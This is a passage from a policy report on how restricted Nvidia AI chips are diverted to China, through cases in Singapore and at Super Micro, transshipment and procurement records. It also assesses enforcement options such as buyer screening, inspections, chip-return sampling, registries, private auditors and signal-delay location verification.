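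Fakti.bg's *Fifth Defendant in Nvidia Chip Case in Singapore* reports on the charge sheets against Shi Bingzhe, which allege that two companies linked to Shi acquired 917 servers, worth over $100 million, from Aperia International in 41 transactions between May 2024 and February 2025. If the charges are right, Aperia, which had promised to use its servers, was selling some of them about once a week. Its suppliers either did not check on the machines after delivery or did not notice that they were gone. The police investigation began with an anonymous tip.

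Nobody has established in court where the servers ended up. According to The Standard's *Singapore charges one more individual with AI chip fraud*, Singapore's home affairs minister said in March 2025 that they had gone on to Malaysia but that it was unclear whether Malaysia was the final destination. The authorities have said only that the servers may have contained Nvidia chips. The charges are for deceiving the suppliers and handling the proceeds, so prosecutors do not need to prove that anything reached China.

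By November 2026, prosecutors had charged five people and six companies. The Straits Times reports that lawyers for Alan Wei, Aperia's former chief executive, and for the Aperia companies say their clients will contest all the charges. Shi faces 41 charges, according to The Business Times' *Man handed 41 charges in relation to Nvidia chips case in Singapore*, and is due back in court on January 4, 2027.

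The case also shows that a billing address is weak evidence of where chips are. Customers in Singapore accounted for 18% of Nvidia's revenue in the fiscal year that ended in early 2025, but Singapore's government said only about 1% of the company's chips physically went to data centers there.

### The Super Micro case

The Super Micro indictment of March 2026 alleges a much larger scheme. The three defendants are Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder and board member of Super Micro; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, a contractor whom prosecutors describe as a broker and "fixer". They are charged with conspiring to violate export controls, to smuggle goods and to defraud the United States. The export-control charge carries up to 20 years in prison.

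The Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* describes the alleged route. Liaw and Chang had a company in Southeast Asia, which the indictment calls Company-1, order servers as if for its own use. Super Micro often assembled the servers in the United States and shipped them to its facilities in Taiwan. The servers then went to Company-1, and a logistics company repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China. Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers between 2024 and 2025. The indictment alleges that most of them went to China, but it gives a value for only some of those, at least $510 million worth sent in a few weeks of April and May 2025.

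Super Micro had good reason to look closely at Company-1. The Wire China's *Inside Job* (2026) calculates that this customer supplied one in every 20 dollars Super Micro earned in those two years. As the orders grew, the compliance team put holds on shipments and started audits, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), which draws on the indictment. Liaw and Chang allegedly worked to get the holds lifted. Chang is also accused of arranging for a "friendly" auditor and helping to produce false leases to make it appear that Company-1 had enough data center space for its purchases.

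The defendants allegedly also filled Company-1's storage sites with thousands of replicas to stand in for the machines already sent to China. Super Micro's auditors saw some of the replicas in August 2025. Surveillance cameras allegedly recorded Sun and another broker preparing some of the same replicas for a Commerce Department inspection that December.

These checks failed for different reasons. The compliance team spotted the problem, but senior colleagues with an interest in the sales could overrule or mislead it. The physical inspections were vulnerable because a replica with the right box and serial number can pass for a real server if nobody switches it on. In an earlier internal review, in 2024, a Super Micro board member examined 11 export transactions and found no evidence of diversion, although the alleged smuggling was already under way, according to *Supermicro investigation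 clears CEO in alleged $2.5 billion smuggling scheme* (Gerut, 2026).

Sun pleaded guilty on October 8, 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to obstruct justice, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and his trial is set for March 2027. Chang was a fugitive when prosecutors announced the charges. Super Micro is not a defendant and describes itself as a victim. An investigation by its independent directors found no evidence that current senior managers knew of the scheme. But a grand jury and the Securities and Exchange Commission have subpoenaed the company, and authorities in Taiwan detained four of its employees for questioning in July 2026.

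### What trade records reveal about transshipment

Researchers without subpoena powers can still find traces of diversion in public documents. C4ADS, an American nonprofit that gets most of its funding from the US government, published the broadest such study on September 9, 2026. C4ADS (2026) combined three kinds of records and traced a different pathway with each:

| Pathway | Records | Finding |
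|---|---|---|
| Direct purchases by Chinese universities and research institutions | Chinese government records, July 2025 to January 2026 | At least 56 restricted chips, worth $1.7 million |
| Transshipment through Vietnam, India and Malaysia | Southeast Asian trade data, 2023 to 2025 | 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million |
| Opaque corporate ownership | Corporate data | Megaspeed, a Singaporean importer whose owners may have ties to China |

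The first two sums add up to about $15 million, less than 1% of what Company-1 allegedly bought. C4ADS counted only chips that a document explicitly mentioned, and considers its figures almost certainly too low. The third pathway involves far more hardware, since Megaspeed imported a total of $4.6 billion of Nvidia products between 2022 and 2025. C4ADS does not claim that all of it went to China, although Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold* presents the figure as if it did.

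The trade data help explain why transshipment is hard to stop. Vietnam has chip-testing facilities, so a shipment there from Taiwan has a plausible purpose. Some of the chips then continued to Hong Kong, where two companies, Profit New Limited and ELB International, dominated the imports. Several valuable shipments had no entries for weight, freight or insurance, and some had suspiciously round declared values. US law still requires a license for the trip from Vietnam to Hong Kong, but the customs officers in both places work for other governments.

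Profit New traded $8.7 million worth of chips on one day in March 2025. If the $13.4 million includes that day's trade, about two thirds of it came from one day, so the "consistent pattern" that C4ADS describes is clearer in the number of shipments than in their value. An earlier investigation, All Eyes on Wagner's *China gets Nvidia GPU for the AI race through Vietnam and Malaysia* (2025), found one of the same importers. It identified six shipments of A100s and H100s worth $642,060, including 24 A100s that a Vietnamese company sent to ELB International in 2024.

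### Delivery through local suppliers

Once a chip is in China, selling it is legal under Chinese law, and some buyers publish their contracts. *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* (C4ADS, 2026) reports purchases by universities in Beijing, Shanghai and at least four other cities. The report found that the chips were often minor items in large contracts, and that the sellers were often regional resellers with no established license to sell Nvidia products. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state institute, for example, awarded a contract for four A100s to a supplier that was not an authorized Nvidia distributor.

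Some buyers are on the Entity List, including Northwestern Polytechnical University, which does research on military aircraft and missiles and has been listed since 2001. In October 2026, the university bought two H200s from a local technology company for 874,700 yuan (about $123,000), according to Financial Express' *China military-linked university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist*, which draws on a Reuters investigation. It also signed five contracts that year to rent computing power from Chinese companies. Reuters found these deals among 26 procurement and corporate records from 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia H200 chips reach Chinese universities through local suppliers and rented servers*.

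China's military buys in a similar way. Costello (2026), of the business intelligence firm WireScreen, analyzed more than 3,800 military and government procurement records and identified a network of 374 companies, including shell companies and commercial intermediaries. Around 500 of the records involve military units seeking Nvidia products between 2019 and 2025 (Thubron, *China's military obtained Nvidia chips despite US export controls, report claims*). Many were for a single server with eight chips. Such a server is far too small to train a leading model, but a laboratory can use it to adapt an existing model for military research.

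Some of the suppliers are publicly listed as Nvidia partners. The Wire China's *Nvidia's China Partners and the PLA* (2026) compared Nvidia's partner directory with procurement records and found that at least 23 of the more than 120 Chinese partners had won contracts since 2022 from organizations that are on the Entity List or have military ties. The records do not show that every contract included Nvidia products. Nvidia replied that any company can join the partner network and that members do not necessarily receive products from Nvidia.

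Procurement records are good evidence of demand but weaker evidence of smuggling. An award names the winning bidder but does not confirm delivery, and it rarely shows how the chips entered China. Suppliers could have imported A100s lawfully before October 2022 and A800s before November 2023. Reuters found similar purchases in 2024 but could not rule out that the sellers were using old stock, according to The Straits Times' *China acquired recently banned Nvidia chips in Super Micro and Dell servers*. Old stock cannot explain a B200, which Nvidia released after the controls began. Since January 2026, an H200 could also have entered under a license and then passed to a buyer the license did not cover. Once chips are in China, US enforcement depends almost entirely on what the supplier and the Chinese government are willing to disclose.

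### Chips made abroad for a hidden customer

The routes described so far move finished American chips. A Chinese company can also design its own chip and order it from a foreign foundry through another company so that the foundry does not know who the chip is for.

The best-known example involves Huawei, which has been on the Entity List since 2019. In October 2024, the Canadian research firm TechInsights took apart a Huawei Ascend 910B and found a die made by TSMC. TSMC had been making a matching design for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, and stopped supplying the company. Sophgo denied having any business relationship with Huawei. In January 2025, BIS added Sophgo to the Entity List, along with 15 other organizations in China and Singapore.

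BIS also changed the rules for foundries that month. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) explains why a foundry can have trouble telling whether a customer's chip is over the performance thresholds:

- **The old warning sign was too narrow.** Since 2023, foundries had been told to be suspicious of a product with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory. BIS concluded that chips with fewer transistors could exceed the thresholds too.
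- **The foundry may not see the finished product.** A customer can have another company package the silicon, and the packaged product may be more powerful than the foundry expected.
- **The design is hard to read.** Contracts can forbid a foundry from analyzing the customer's design file, and performance is difficult to judge from the file anyway.

The January 2025 rule shifted the burden of proof to foundries and packaging companies, which now need a license to export certain advanced chips anywhere in the world unless they can show that an exemption applies. The exemptions depend on lists of approved chip designers and packaging companies, and on criteria for authorizing other designers. BIS also wanted foundries to rely on facts they could verify, so that they would no longer have to take the customer's word for how fast a chip is. A foundry knows which manufacturing process it used, and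 it can confirm the number of transistors with the packaging company.

In November 2026, BIS tightened the rule again, leaving foundries fewer ways to treat a chip as uncontrolled and adding a license requirement tied to the company that designed it, according to the National Law Review. The designer requirement makes it harder to get a restricted company's chip approved on technical grounds alone, but it brings back the problem of customers lying about their identity. Foundries are better placed to investigate customers than server resellers are, because they have few customers for advanced chips and work with each for months before production.

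### The economics of smuggling

Export controls make chips scarce in China, which raises their price. Epoch AI's cases include a trader who reportedly bought about $50 million of hardware and resold it for $103 million, and another who turned $180 million into $230 million. These figures come from what traders told journalists, so they are less reliable than sums in a court record. Epoch AI considers resale prices of 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price plausible. Prosecutors in Singapore accuse Wei of spending more than S$38 million of criminal gains on a house.

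Many dealers sell restricted chips inside China, so arresting one supplier abroad leaves most of the sales network intact. In 2024, reporters from the *Wall Street Journal* found more than 70 distributors selling restricted chips, and the *New York Times* found nearly 100 stores claiming to sell them. One vendor described customers who ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time. The Chinese government discourages companies from buying American chips but reportedly often ignores the gray market.

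Manufacturers have mixed incentives to prevent diversion. A diverted server brings in as much revenue as any other, and a manufacturer's liability for a reseller's conduct depends largely on what the manufacturer knew. Daniel Gerkin, a lawyer at Kirkland & Ellis, told Reuters that it would presumably be hard for the government to pursue a manufacturer that had done sufficient due diligence. This gives a company a reason to screen its customers, but less reason to keep investigating once it has documented enough diligence to defend itself. Ignoring warning signs is still risky, because doing so can count as knowledge under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR).

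Nvidia argues that smuggling makes little commercial sense because the company provides no service or support for diverted systems, which are becoming larger and more complex. Lack of support is a real problem for the buyer of a 72-chip rack. It matters less for the buyer of an eight-chip server, and businesses in China already repair restricted Nvidia chips.

The reward for smuggling also changes with US policy. According to the *Financial Times*, smugglers moved over $1 billion of AI chips into China between April and July 2025, while the United States was blocking sales of the H20. Epoch AI notes that demand for smuggled chips appeared to fall after Washington lifted that restriction, though it is unclear whether the decline lasted, because China then restricted H20 imports. Legal sales of H200s could similarly reduce the premium on comparable chips, but would have less effect on the premium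 for the B200, which was the most sought-after chip on the gray market in mid-2025 and is too powerful to qualify for the January 2026 licensing policy.

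## Checking buyers and inspecting data centers

A seller can screen a buyer before shipping chips. After delivery, an inspector can check the chips in person or by video, or ask the owner to send one back. BIS does some of these checks itself and leaves others to exporters, and a few have only been proposed.

Avellar and Grunewald rated each check by how reliably it would expose three kinds of adversary: a well-funded buyer with links to a state, a company that buys through shell companies or intermediaries, and a broker set up to supply restricted customers. "High" means all three would find the check hard to evade. "Medium" means a sophisticated adversary has a way around it. "Low" means a moderately resourced adversary could defeat it alone. The ratings are their own judgment, and they did not test any of the checks.

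| Check | Who would do it | Effectiveness | Maturity |
|---|---|---|---|
| KYC checks on the buyer | Exporter or accredited auditor | Medium | Established |
| Comparing declared use with line of business | Accredited auditor | Low | Relatively established |
| Tracing export documents | Exporter, auditor or BIS | Low | Relatively established |
| On-site inspection | BIS or auditor | High | Established |
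| Fixed cameras | BIS or auditor | Medium | Relatively established |
| Video walkthrough | BIS or auditor | Medium | Relatively established |
| Short-notice return of a chip | BIS or auditor | High | Novel |

### Screening the buyer

An exporter's compliance staff usually do the KYC checks. They collect the buyer's name, address, date of incorporation, declared affiliations and financial statements, and sometimes compare these with a local business registry. For high-risk orders, Avellar and Grunewald recommend that staff also record who owns the company, how much each owner holds, who runs it, and where it will install the chips. The staff then compare the names with the Entity List and other government lists. Commercial software can search corporate filings for less obvious links to a listed company, but it finds only links in its data.

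A new shell company has few records to search. Setting one up online takes hours or days and costs a few thousand dollars, while investigators can need years to expose it, according to *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. A mismatch between the buyer and the order is often a better clue. Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem* describes the case of ALX Solutions, a California company formed 20 days after BIS began requiring licenses for the chips it allegedly exported. Prosecutors, who charged two people in August 2025, say the company named freight forwarders as the final recipients and took payment from companies in China and Hong Kong that were not named in the shipping papers.

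The law firm also advises suppliers to confirm that a buyer has enough power, cooling and floor space. This can be a demanding test, because at about 2 kilowatts per chip for the whole facility, a thousand eight-chip servers need roughly 16 megawatts, which a rented office cannot supply. Checking whether the order fits the buyer's line of business is a weaker test, because a smuggler can set up or buy a company that would plausibly need the chips.

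Sellers have little incentive to investigate more than they must to avoid liability. BIS tries to counter this with guidance that forbids companies to "self-blind", for example by telling sales staff to discourage customers from discussing what the chips are for. Under the stricter November 2026 rule, if a data center refuses to provide information about its customers, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

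Avellar and Grunewald also propose auditing the KYC checks. Exporters would upload a report on each large customer, and BIS software would compare the reports with licenses and shipment records to find customers without a report. They rate this "medium" too. An audit would expose an exporter that skipped the screening, but a well-prepared front company could still pass the screening.

### Tracing the paperwork

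In document tracing, an auditor picks a random sample of exported chips and uses records to follow each one from the manufacturer to the data center. The auditor first compares the license, purchase order and invoice with the electronic declaration that the exporter files before shipment, then matches these with the carrier's tracking data, the air waybill or bill of lading, and the warehouse's record of what arrived. If a receipt is missing or an address has changed, the auditor asks for an explanation. The auditor does not need access to the data center, and software could do much of the work. BIS has the authority to review such records, though it is unclear how systematically it does so.

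The parties to a sale write most of these documents themselves. NYU's *Trust, But Verify…Therein Lies the Rub* (2024) makes this point about end-use certificates, in which buyers state what they will do with the goods. Smugglers will not disclose their plans on a certificate, so an audit that relies on certificates is no more reliable than the people who signed them. An auditor who compares the forms will find no discrepancy if they all carry the same false description of the goods, like those in Operation Gatekeeper.

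Chips also become harder to trace once a foreign company owns them, because US officials may need another government's help to see that company's records. Avellar and Grunewald would therefore use document tracing mainly to confirm that American companies and their foreign subsidiaries are not selling directly to prohibited customers. But most known schemes involve a later sale.

### Visiting the data center

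BIS calls its own visits end-use checks. Before shipment, a pre-license check tests whether the buyer is genuine. A post-shipment verification tests whether the goods arrived and whether the buyer is using them as authorized.

The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (2026) describes how a check works. A specialist at BIS searches shipping and license records for risky transactions and proposes a visit. BIS arranges the visit with the US embassy and the foreign government or company. An officer then goes to the site, looks for the goods and recommends one of three ratings. "Favorable" means the buyer is complying, and "unfavorable" means there are signs of a violation. "Unverified" means the officer could not complete the check, perhaps because the company had no office at its stated address. An unfavorable rating should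 lead to an investigation, and either an unfavorable or an unverified rating should put the company on an internal watch list.

The audit covered 676 checks from fiscal years 2022 and 2023, which mainly concerned diversion to Russia and Belarus. BIS rated 544 favorable, 38 unfavorable and 94 unverified, meaning the officer could not establish the facts. BIS cites the nearly 20% that were not favorable as evidence that the checks work. The checks do catch some problems, but most of that 20% were unverified.

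The auditors found weaknesses at both ends of the process. Specialists searched millions of shipping records largely by hand, without a common method. One looked back 12 months, and another as far as five years. Of the 157 checks that the auditors examined closely, 111 had no shipping records or other supporting evidence in BIS's case system, so supervisors approved ratings without seeing what the officer had collected. Adding one company to the watch list took 706 days.

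A second audit, the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement Efforts* (2026), covered China and Hong Kong. In fiscal year 2024, BIS selected 174 of about 1.79 million exports for post-shipment verification, or roughly one in 10,000. BIS had objected to a similar comparison in the first audit because most American exports are outside its jurisdiction and many, such as farm products, pose little risk. That objection to the percentage is fair, but BIS also lost track of checks it had already approved. Of 642 checks over five years, 99 stayed open for months or years, and 23 of those never took place. BIS's managers learned this from the auditors. Both audits cover all kinds of goods, so they show how well BIS runs inspections in general but show little about AI chips in particular.

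Avellar and Grunewald propose that before inspectors visit a data center, the company send them an inventory with serial numbers, a map of the racks and the names of its representatives. Inspectors would count the machines, read the serial numbers on a random sample and photograph what they saw. Because of the dummy servers in the Super Micro case, they would also confirm that the equipment works and look for altered labels. They would check people's credentials too, since one defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from the site's law firm. The surest test of a machine is attestation, in which a running chip proves its identity cryptographically, but it takes more time.

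Even a perfect inspection only establishes where the chips are that day. CNAS describes a case, first reported by The Information, in which a Malaysian broker helped a Chinese company buy about 2,400 H100s for $120 million. The broker rented space in a Malaysian data center to hold the chips in case Nvidia's staff inspected them, and some weeks later the chips went to China. An inspector who visited during those weeks would have found genuine, working chips at the declared address. Later unannounced visits could have revealed that the chips were missing, but too late to stop the shipment.

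Inspections can also come late. The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed, the Singaporean importer, in 2024 and inspected it on site with local authorities in June 2025, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*. Nvidia stopped selling to the company that month.

On-site visits are the most intrusive of these checks and take a lot of labor. Grunewald's *Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement* estimates that a private inspection program would cost about $2.5 million a year for every million chips, with 70 inspections a month, or roughly $3,000 per visit.

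### Inspecting by video

Video lets inspectors check a data center remotely. Fixed cameras can monitor the racks continuously, a method weapons inspectors have used for decades. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) monitors nuclear material with cameras in tamper-indicating containers, and UN inspectors in Iraq installed remote-controlled cameras at missile-engine test stands. Alternatively, an employee can carry a camera through the data center while an auditor gives directions. The auditor might ask to see a particular rack, or have the employee open a server and show the serial numbers inside.

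The main new threat is AI-generated video, which could replace the live feed with fake footage of a compliant facility. Avellar and Grunewald suggest several defenses. The auditor should control the encrypted video connection and make unpredictable requests, such as asking an employee to hold up a code. Each fixed camera should have a cryptographic identity and be in view of another camera, which would record anyone tampering with it. Laser scanners could detect movement around the racks independently of the video.

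These measures make it more likely that the picture is real and live. They are less useful against a convincing replica, which can fool an auditor even when the picture is real. An inspector in the room can pick up a suspicious server and test it, while a remote auditor has to rely on the company's employees to do so.

Cameras also cover only the sites that inspectors know about. The IAEA's early inspections focused on particular facilities, which is partly why it failed to detect Iraq's secret nuclear weapons program before the 1990s. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) expect hidden data centers to be hard to find and recommend tracking the chips instead, from manufacture onward. Inspectors would count the chips at each declared site, and cameras would then show whether any were removed.

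### Asking for a chip back

Under a return program, BIS would pick serial numbers at random and give each owner 24 to 48 hours to send in the chip. The owner would ship it by an established courier to a nearby US embassy, consulate or commercial office. Staff would check the chip's identity, look for tampering and return it. The deadline is meant to be too short to bring a chip back from China. A late or missing chip would trigger an investigation or a visit.

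Owners cannot prepare for this check as they can for a scheduled inspection, because they do not know which chip BIS will request. A smuggler would need to keep every chip within reach or produce a convincing substitute, such as another chip with a copied serial number. Embassy staff would need secure storage and training to recognize substitutes. Avellar and Grunewald suggest starting in a few high-risk places, such as Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand.

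The burden on owners looks manageable. CNAS's *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023) proposed inspecting one chip in 2,000 each year. In a study cited by Avellar and Grunewald, a fleet of 1,056 A100s and H100s needed replacements for about 0.45% of its chips a year, or nine in every 2,000. Inspections would add about one removal to every nine that technicians already make. BIS could also lend the owner a spare. The proposal probably suits eight-chip servers better than 72-chip racks, where chips are more tightly integrated with the rest of the machine.

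In 2023, CNAS estimated that the program, which nobody has tried, would cost $200 per chip for shipping and handling, plus about $10.8 million a year in fixed costs, mostly for staff at 30 offices. At 5,000 inspections a year, the total would be about $2,400 per chip, not much less than the cost of a site visit. At 500 a year, it would be nearly $22,000 per chip.

### How many checks are enough

BIS does not have to inspect every chip to learn whether a large number are missing. Suppose that a share *f* of the chips has gone and an inspector checks *n* of them at random. Each check has a probability of 1 − *f* of finding the chip in place, so the probability that all *n* checks do so is (1 − *f*)^*n*. The chance of finding at least one gap is therefore:

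1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*

If 5% of the chips are missing, 60 random checks have about a 95% chance (1 − 0.95^60) of finding at least one missing chip. The number of checks needed for a detection probability *p* is *n* = ln(1 − *p*) ÷ ln(1 − *f*), where *f* is the fraction of chips missing.

| Share of chips missing | Checks for a 95% chance of finding a gap |
|---|---|
| 20% | 14 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
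| 0.1% | 2,995 |

The formula applies when the stock is much larger than the sample, and it does not include the total number of chips. Sixty checks are therefore about as likely to reveal a 5% shortfall among 100,000 chips as among 10,000.

A government may care more about the absolute number of missing chips, however, since a developer needs a certain number to train a large model. CNAS set out to detect the loss of 10,000 chips. That is 1% of a stock of one million exported chips, and 229 checks give 90% confidence of detecting it. Repeating this every six months takes about 460 checks a year. In a stock of ten million, 10,000 chips are 0.1%, so the program needs about ten times as many checks.

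All this assumes that the inspector is sampling from a complete list. Suppose a company received 1,000 servers and secretly sold 50. If it writes the inventory itself and leaves those 50 off, the inspector can check all 950 servers on the list and find none missing, even though 5% of the original servers are gone.

An outdated registry causes false alarms. If nobody recorded the 0.45% of chips that fail and leave service each year, a million-chip registry would, after one year, still list 4,500 chips that had left service. A sample of 229 would then have about a 64% chance of including at least one of them, even with no smuggling. Investigators would have to work out whether each missing chip had been scrapped or sold.

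The formula also assumes that inspectors recognize every fake they check. If they notice only a share *d* of the fakes, the chance of finding a gap falls to 1 − (1 − *d* × *f*)^*n*. With 5% of the chips replaced by fakes and 60 checks, an inspector who spots half of the fakes has a 78% chance of catching at least one, while an inspector who spots a tenth of them has a 26% chance. If the fakes fool every inspector, the chance is zero regardless of the number of checks. BIS may therefore be more likely to find a gap by switching on a few servers than by reading the labels on hundreds.

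### A registry and a duty to report resales

BIS does not have the list it would need for sampling. Its license applications and export filings show what companies shipped but not what remains at each site, and its general recordkeeping rules do not require inventory logs. The Data Center Validated End-User program required approved data centers to keep these logs and submit reports every six months. Holland & Knight notes that the November 2026 rule abolished that program.

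ChinaTalk's *How to Enforce the Chip Ban* outlines a registry based on the unique number that each chip receives at the factory. Sellers would register every sale with BIS and report secondhand sales, losses and destroyed chips. BIS would run random checks to confirm that registered owners still had their chips. CNAS estimated in 2023 that a pilot, using some of BIS's existing inspections, could cost less than $1 million.

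The 2025 CNAS paper proposes a simpler version and includes draft legal text. Owners would have to notify BIS when more than 100 controlled computers changed owner or address within three months, if a foreign company or location was involved. The previous owner would file the report by the end of the following month, giving each item's serial number, new owner and new location. Even a move between two buildings of the same company would count. CNAS modeled this on an existing reporting requirement for thermal imaging cameras and believes BIS could introduce it without new powers or a larger budget.

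A smuggler can ignore this duty or split a purchase among several shell companies to stay below the threshold. The draft also counts items instead of chips. A hundred eight-chip servers hold 800 chips, but a hundred 72-chip racks hold 7,200, and an owner could move them all without reporting them if BIS treated each rack as one item. A threshold based on total computing power, like the one in the November 2026 rule, would work better.

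Despite these gaps, a reporting duty would make enforcement easier. An owner who could not produce a registered server and had not reported selling it would have breached that duty, and BIS would not need to prove that the server had reached China. Honest resellers' reports would also show which companies were accumulating chips.

Other governments can collect some of the same information. Malaysia's trade minister said in November 2026 that data centers there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA. Comparing the two could reveal a site that had imported far more chips than it was running.

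### Private auditors

Grunewald's proposal would shift most inspections from BIS to private companies. An importer of AI chips would have to hire an auditor accredited by BIS, either as a license condition or in return for an exemption from licensing. Accounting firms, industrial testing companies such as SGS and TÜV, and new specialists could apply for accreditation. BIS would approve each auditor's inspection plan, receive reports of suspected violations and penalize auditors that did not carry out their plans. No such accreditation system exists yet.

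The proposed 70 inspections a month per million chips would give a 95% chance of noticing within six months that a randomly chosen chip had been diverted, if auditors visited larger sites more often. This is a more ambitious goal than detecting the loss of 10,000 chips, but one visit can cover thousands of chips. The estimated cost is about 0.005% of the chips' purchase price. The number of inspections would grow with the market, whereas BIS needs money from Congress to hire more officers.

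One objection is that the importer chooses and pays the auditor. An auditor who finds missing chips may lose the customer, and other importers may prefer a firm known for finding nothing, so competition could reward lenient inspections as well as efficient ones. The alleged "friendly" auditor in the Super Micro case illustrates the risk, although that inspection was part of the company's own compliance process, without government accreditation.

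Research on factory inspections gives the objection some support. *Essays on Audit Program Design, Audit Quality, and Violation Resolution* (Palmarozzo, 2023) compared four ways a global clothing brand staffed audits of its suppliers' working conditions. The brand's own employees recorded more violations than auditors from the other arrangements. This suggests that an auditor's employer matters, but it does not show how lenient a paid export auditor would be, because the brand was checking its suppliers, while a chip importer would be paying for an inspection of itself.

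Supporters can reply that the importer would not control the inspection plan and that an auditor would risk penalties from BIS. These safeguards work only if BIS can tell a careful inspection from a careless one, since an auditor could make every scheduled visit and check only labels. BIS could repeat a random sample of visits soon after the auditor makes them. By the same arithmetic as before, if an auditor had botched 10% of its inspections, 29 reliable repeat visits would have a 95% chance of exposing at least one. BIS could also assign the auditors and pay them from a common fee, so that no importer could choose a lenient one.

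The other reply is that without private auditors there may be no inspection at all. Erich Grunewald thinks BIS probably conducts very few routine checks on AI chips, and even a moderately reliable auditor would find some diversion that now goes unnoticed. That is a good argument for a trial, though there is little evidence for the details. Grunewald also co-authored the two CNAS papers and the effectiveness ratings, so the agreement among these sources is not independent confirmation. A trial in one high-risk country, with BIS repeating some of the visits, would provide the first real measure of how much private auditors miss.

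## Verifying a chip's location from signal delay

Delay-based location verification tests whether an exported AI chip is still roughly where it should be by timing its reply to a message sent over the internet. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick reply proves that the chip is close to the sender. A working chip can reply within milliseconds, while an inspector has to travel to the data center or look at it through a camera.

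### From round-trip time to a maximum distance

IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, which the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, published in 2024, describes the best-known design. It relies on landmarks, which are ordinary servers at known locations. In its simplest form, a check has four steps:

1. The landmark sends the chip a challenge, such as a new random number, and starts a timer.
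2. The chip signs the challenge with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends the signature back.
3. The landmark stops the timer and uses the chip's public certificate to confirm that this particular chip produced the signature.
4. The landmark converts the elapsed time into a maximum distance.

The challenge must be unpredictable, or someone could collect signed replies in advance and have a computer near the landmark send them. AI chips usually can't run the exchange themselves, so the server's main processor relays the messages. A technical note with the same title, *Location Verification for AI Chips*, and no named author stresses that this processor must only pass on the chip's signed reply and be unable to produce one itself.

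To derive the bound, let *d* be the straight-line distance between landmark and chip, *v* the signal's top speed and *t* the measured round-trip time. The challenge and the reply together travel at least 2*d*, which takes at least 2*d* ÷ *v*. Detours, congestion and the chip's own processing can only add to that. So *t* ≥ 2*d* ÷ *v*, and therefore:

*d* ≤ *v* × *t* ÷ 2

Light in optical fiber covers about 200 km per millisecond, so the chip can be at most 100 km away for each millisecond of round-trip time. If the reply takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is within 1,000 km. It is usually much closer, because cables rarely run straight and network equipment takes time to forward a message.

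A radio or laser link could carry the signal at nearly its speed in a vacuum, about 300 km per millisecond. At that speed, the limit for a 10-millisecond reply grows to 1,500 km. Nobody can get around this looser limit with a faster link, but it fails to clear honest chips more often. In IAPS's example, a chip in Tokyo has a one-way delay of 4.665 milliseconds to a landmark in Osaka. At fiber speed, the chip must be within 933 km of Osaka, which rules out China. At vacuum speed, the limit is 1,400 km, which doesn't rule out Shanghai, about 1,360 km from Osaka. A landmark in Tokyo would solve the problem in this example. IAPS tried the vacuum limit on real network data and thought it might fail to clear honest chips in more than half of cases.

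### A landmark in Singapore

Suppose a company registers its chips at a data center in Johor Bahru, the Malaysian city across the strait from Singapore, and a landmark in Singapore checks them. The distances set a minimum for the round trip:

| Chip's location | Distance from Singapore | Fastest round trip in fiber | Fastest round trip at vacuum speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Johor Bahru | about 20 km | 0.2 ms | 0.1 ms |
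| Southern tip of Hainan, China | about 1,970 km | 19.7 ms | 13.1 ms |
| Shenzhen, China | about 2,600 km | 26 ms | 17.3 ms |

If a chip replies in 3 milliseconds, it is within 300 km of the landmark, or within 450 km if the signal travels at the speed of light in a vacuum. Either way, it can't be in Hainan or on the Chinese mainland. The delay doesn't show whether the chip is in Johor, in Singapore or on a nearby Indonesian island, but that matters little if the aim is to detect diversion to China.

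Now suppose a reseller has moved the chip to Shenzhen. A reply through fiber would take at least 26 milliseconds, and might take 40 with ordinary network delays. A 40-millisecond reply places the chip within 4,000 km of the landmark, a range that includes both Johor and Shenzhen. This does not prove that the chip is in China, but it no longer rules that out. If the chip used to reply in 3 milliseconds, either it has moved or its network connection has changed, and an investigator has a reason to find out which.

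A regulator could require chips in Johor to respond within 13 milliseconds, which no chip in Hainan or on the Chinese mainland could do by any means of communication. Few places allow such a wide margin. IAPS notes that Gdansk in Poland is only about 100 km from the Russian exclave of Kaliningrad, a difference of one millisecond in signal delay.

### Slow replies and false alarms

The person holding a chip can delay its reply but cannot make the signal arrive sooner than physics allows. Any added delay raises *t* and therefore the maximum distance. A smuggler in Shenzhen who needs a reply under 13 milliseconds gains nothing by slowing it down or by routing it through another country, which also adds delay. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) calls round-trip time "one-sided evidence". A fast reply shows that the chip is near the landmark, but a slow one shows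 very little, and does not show that the chip is outside a forbidden region.

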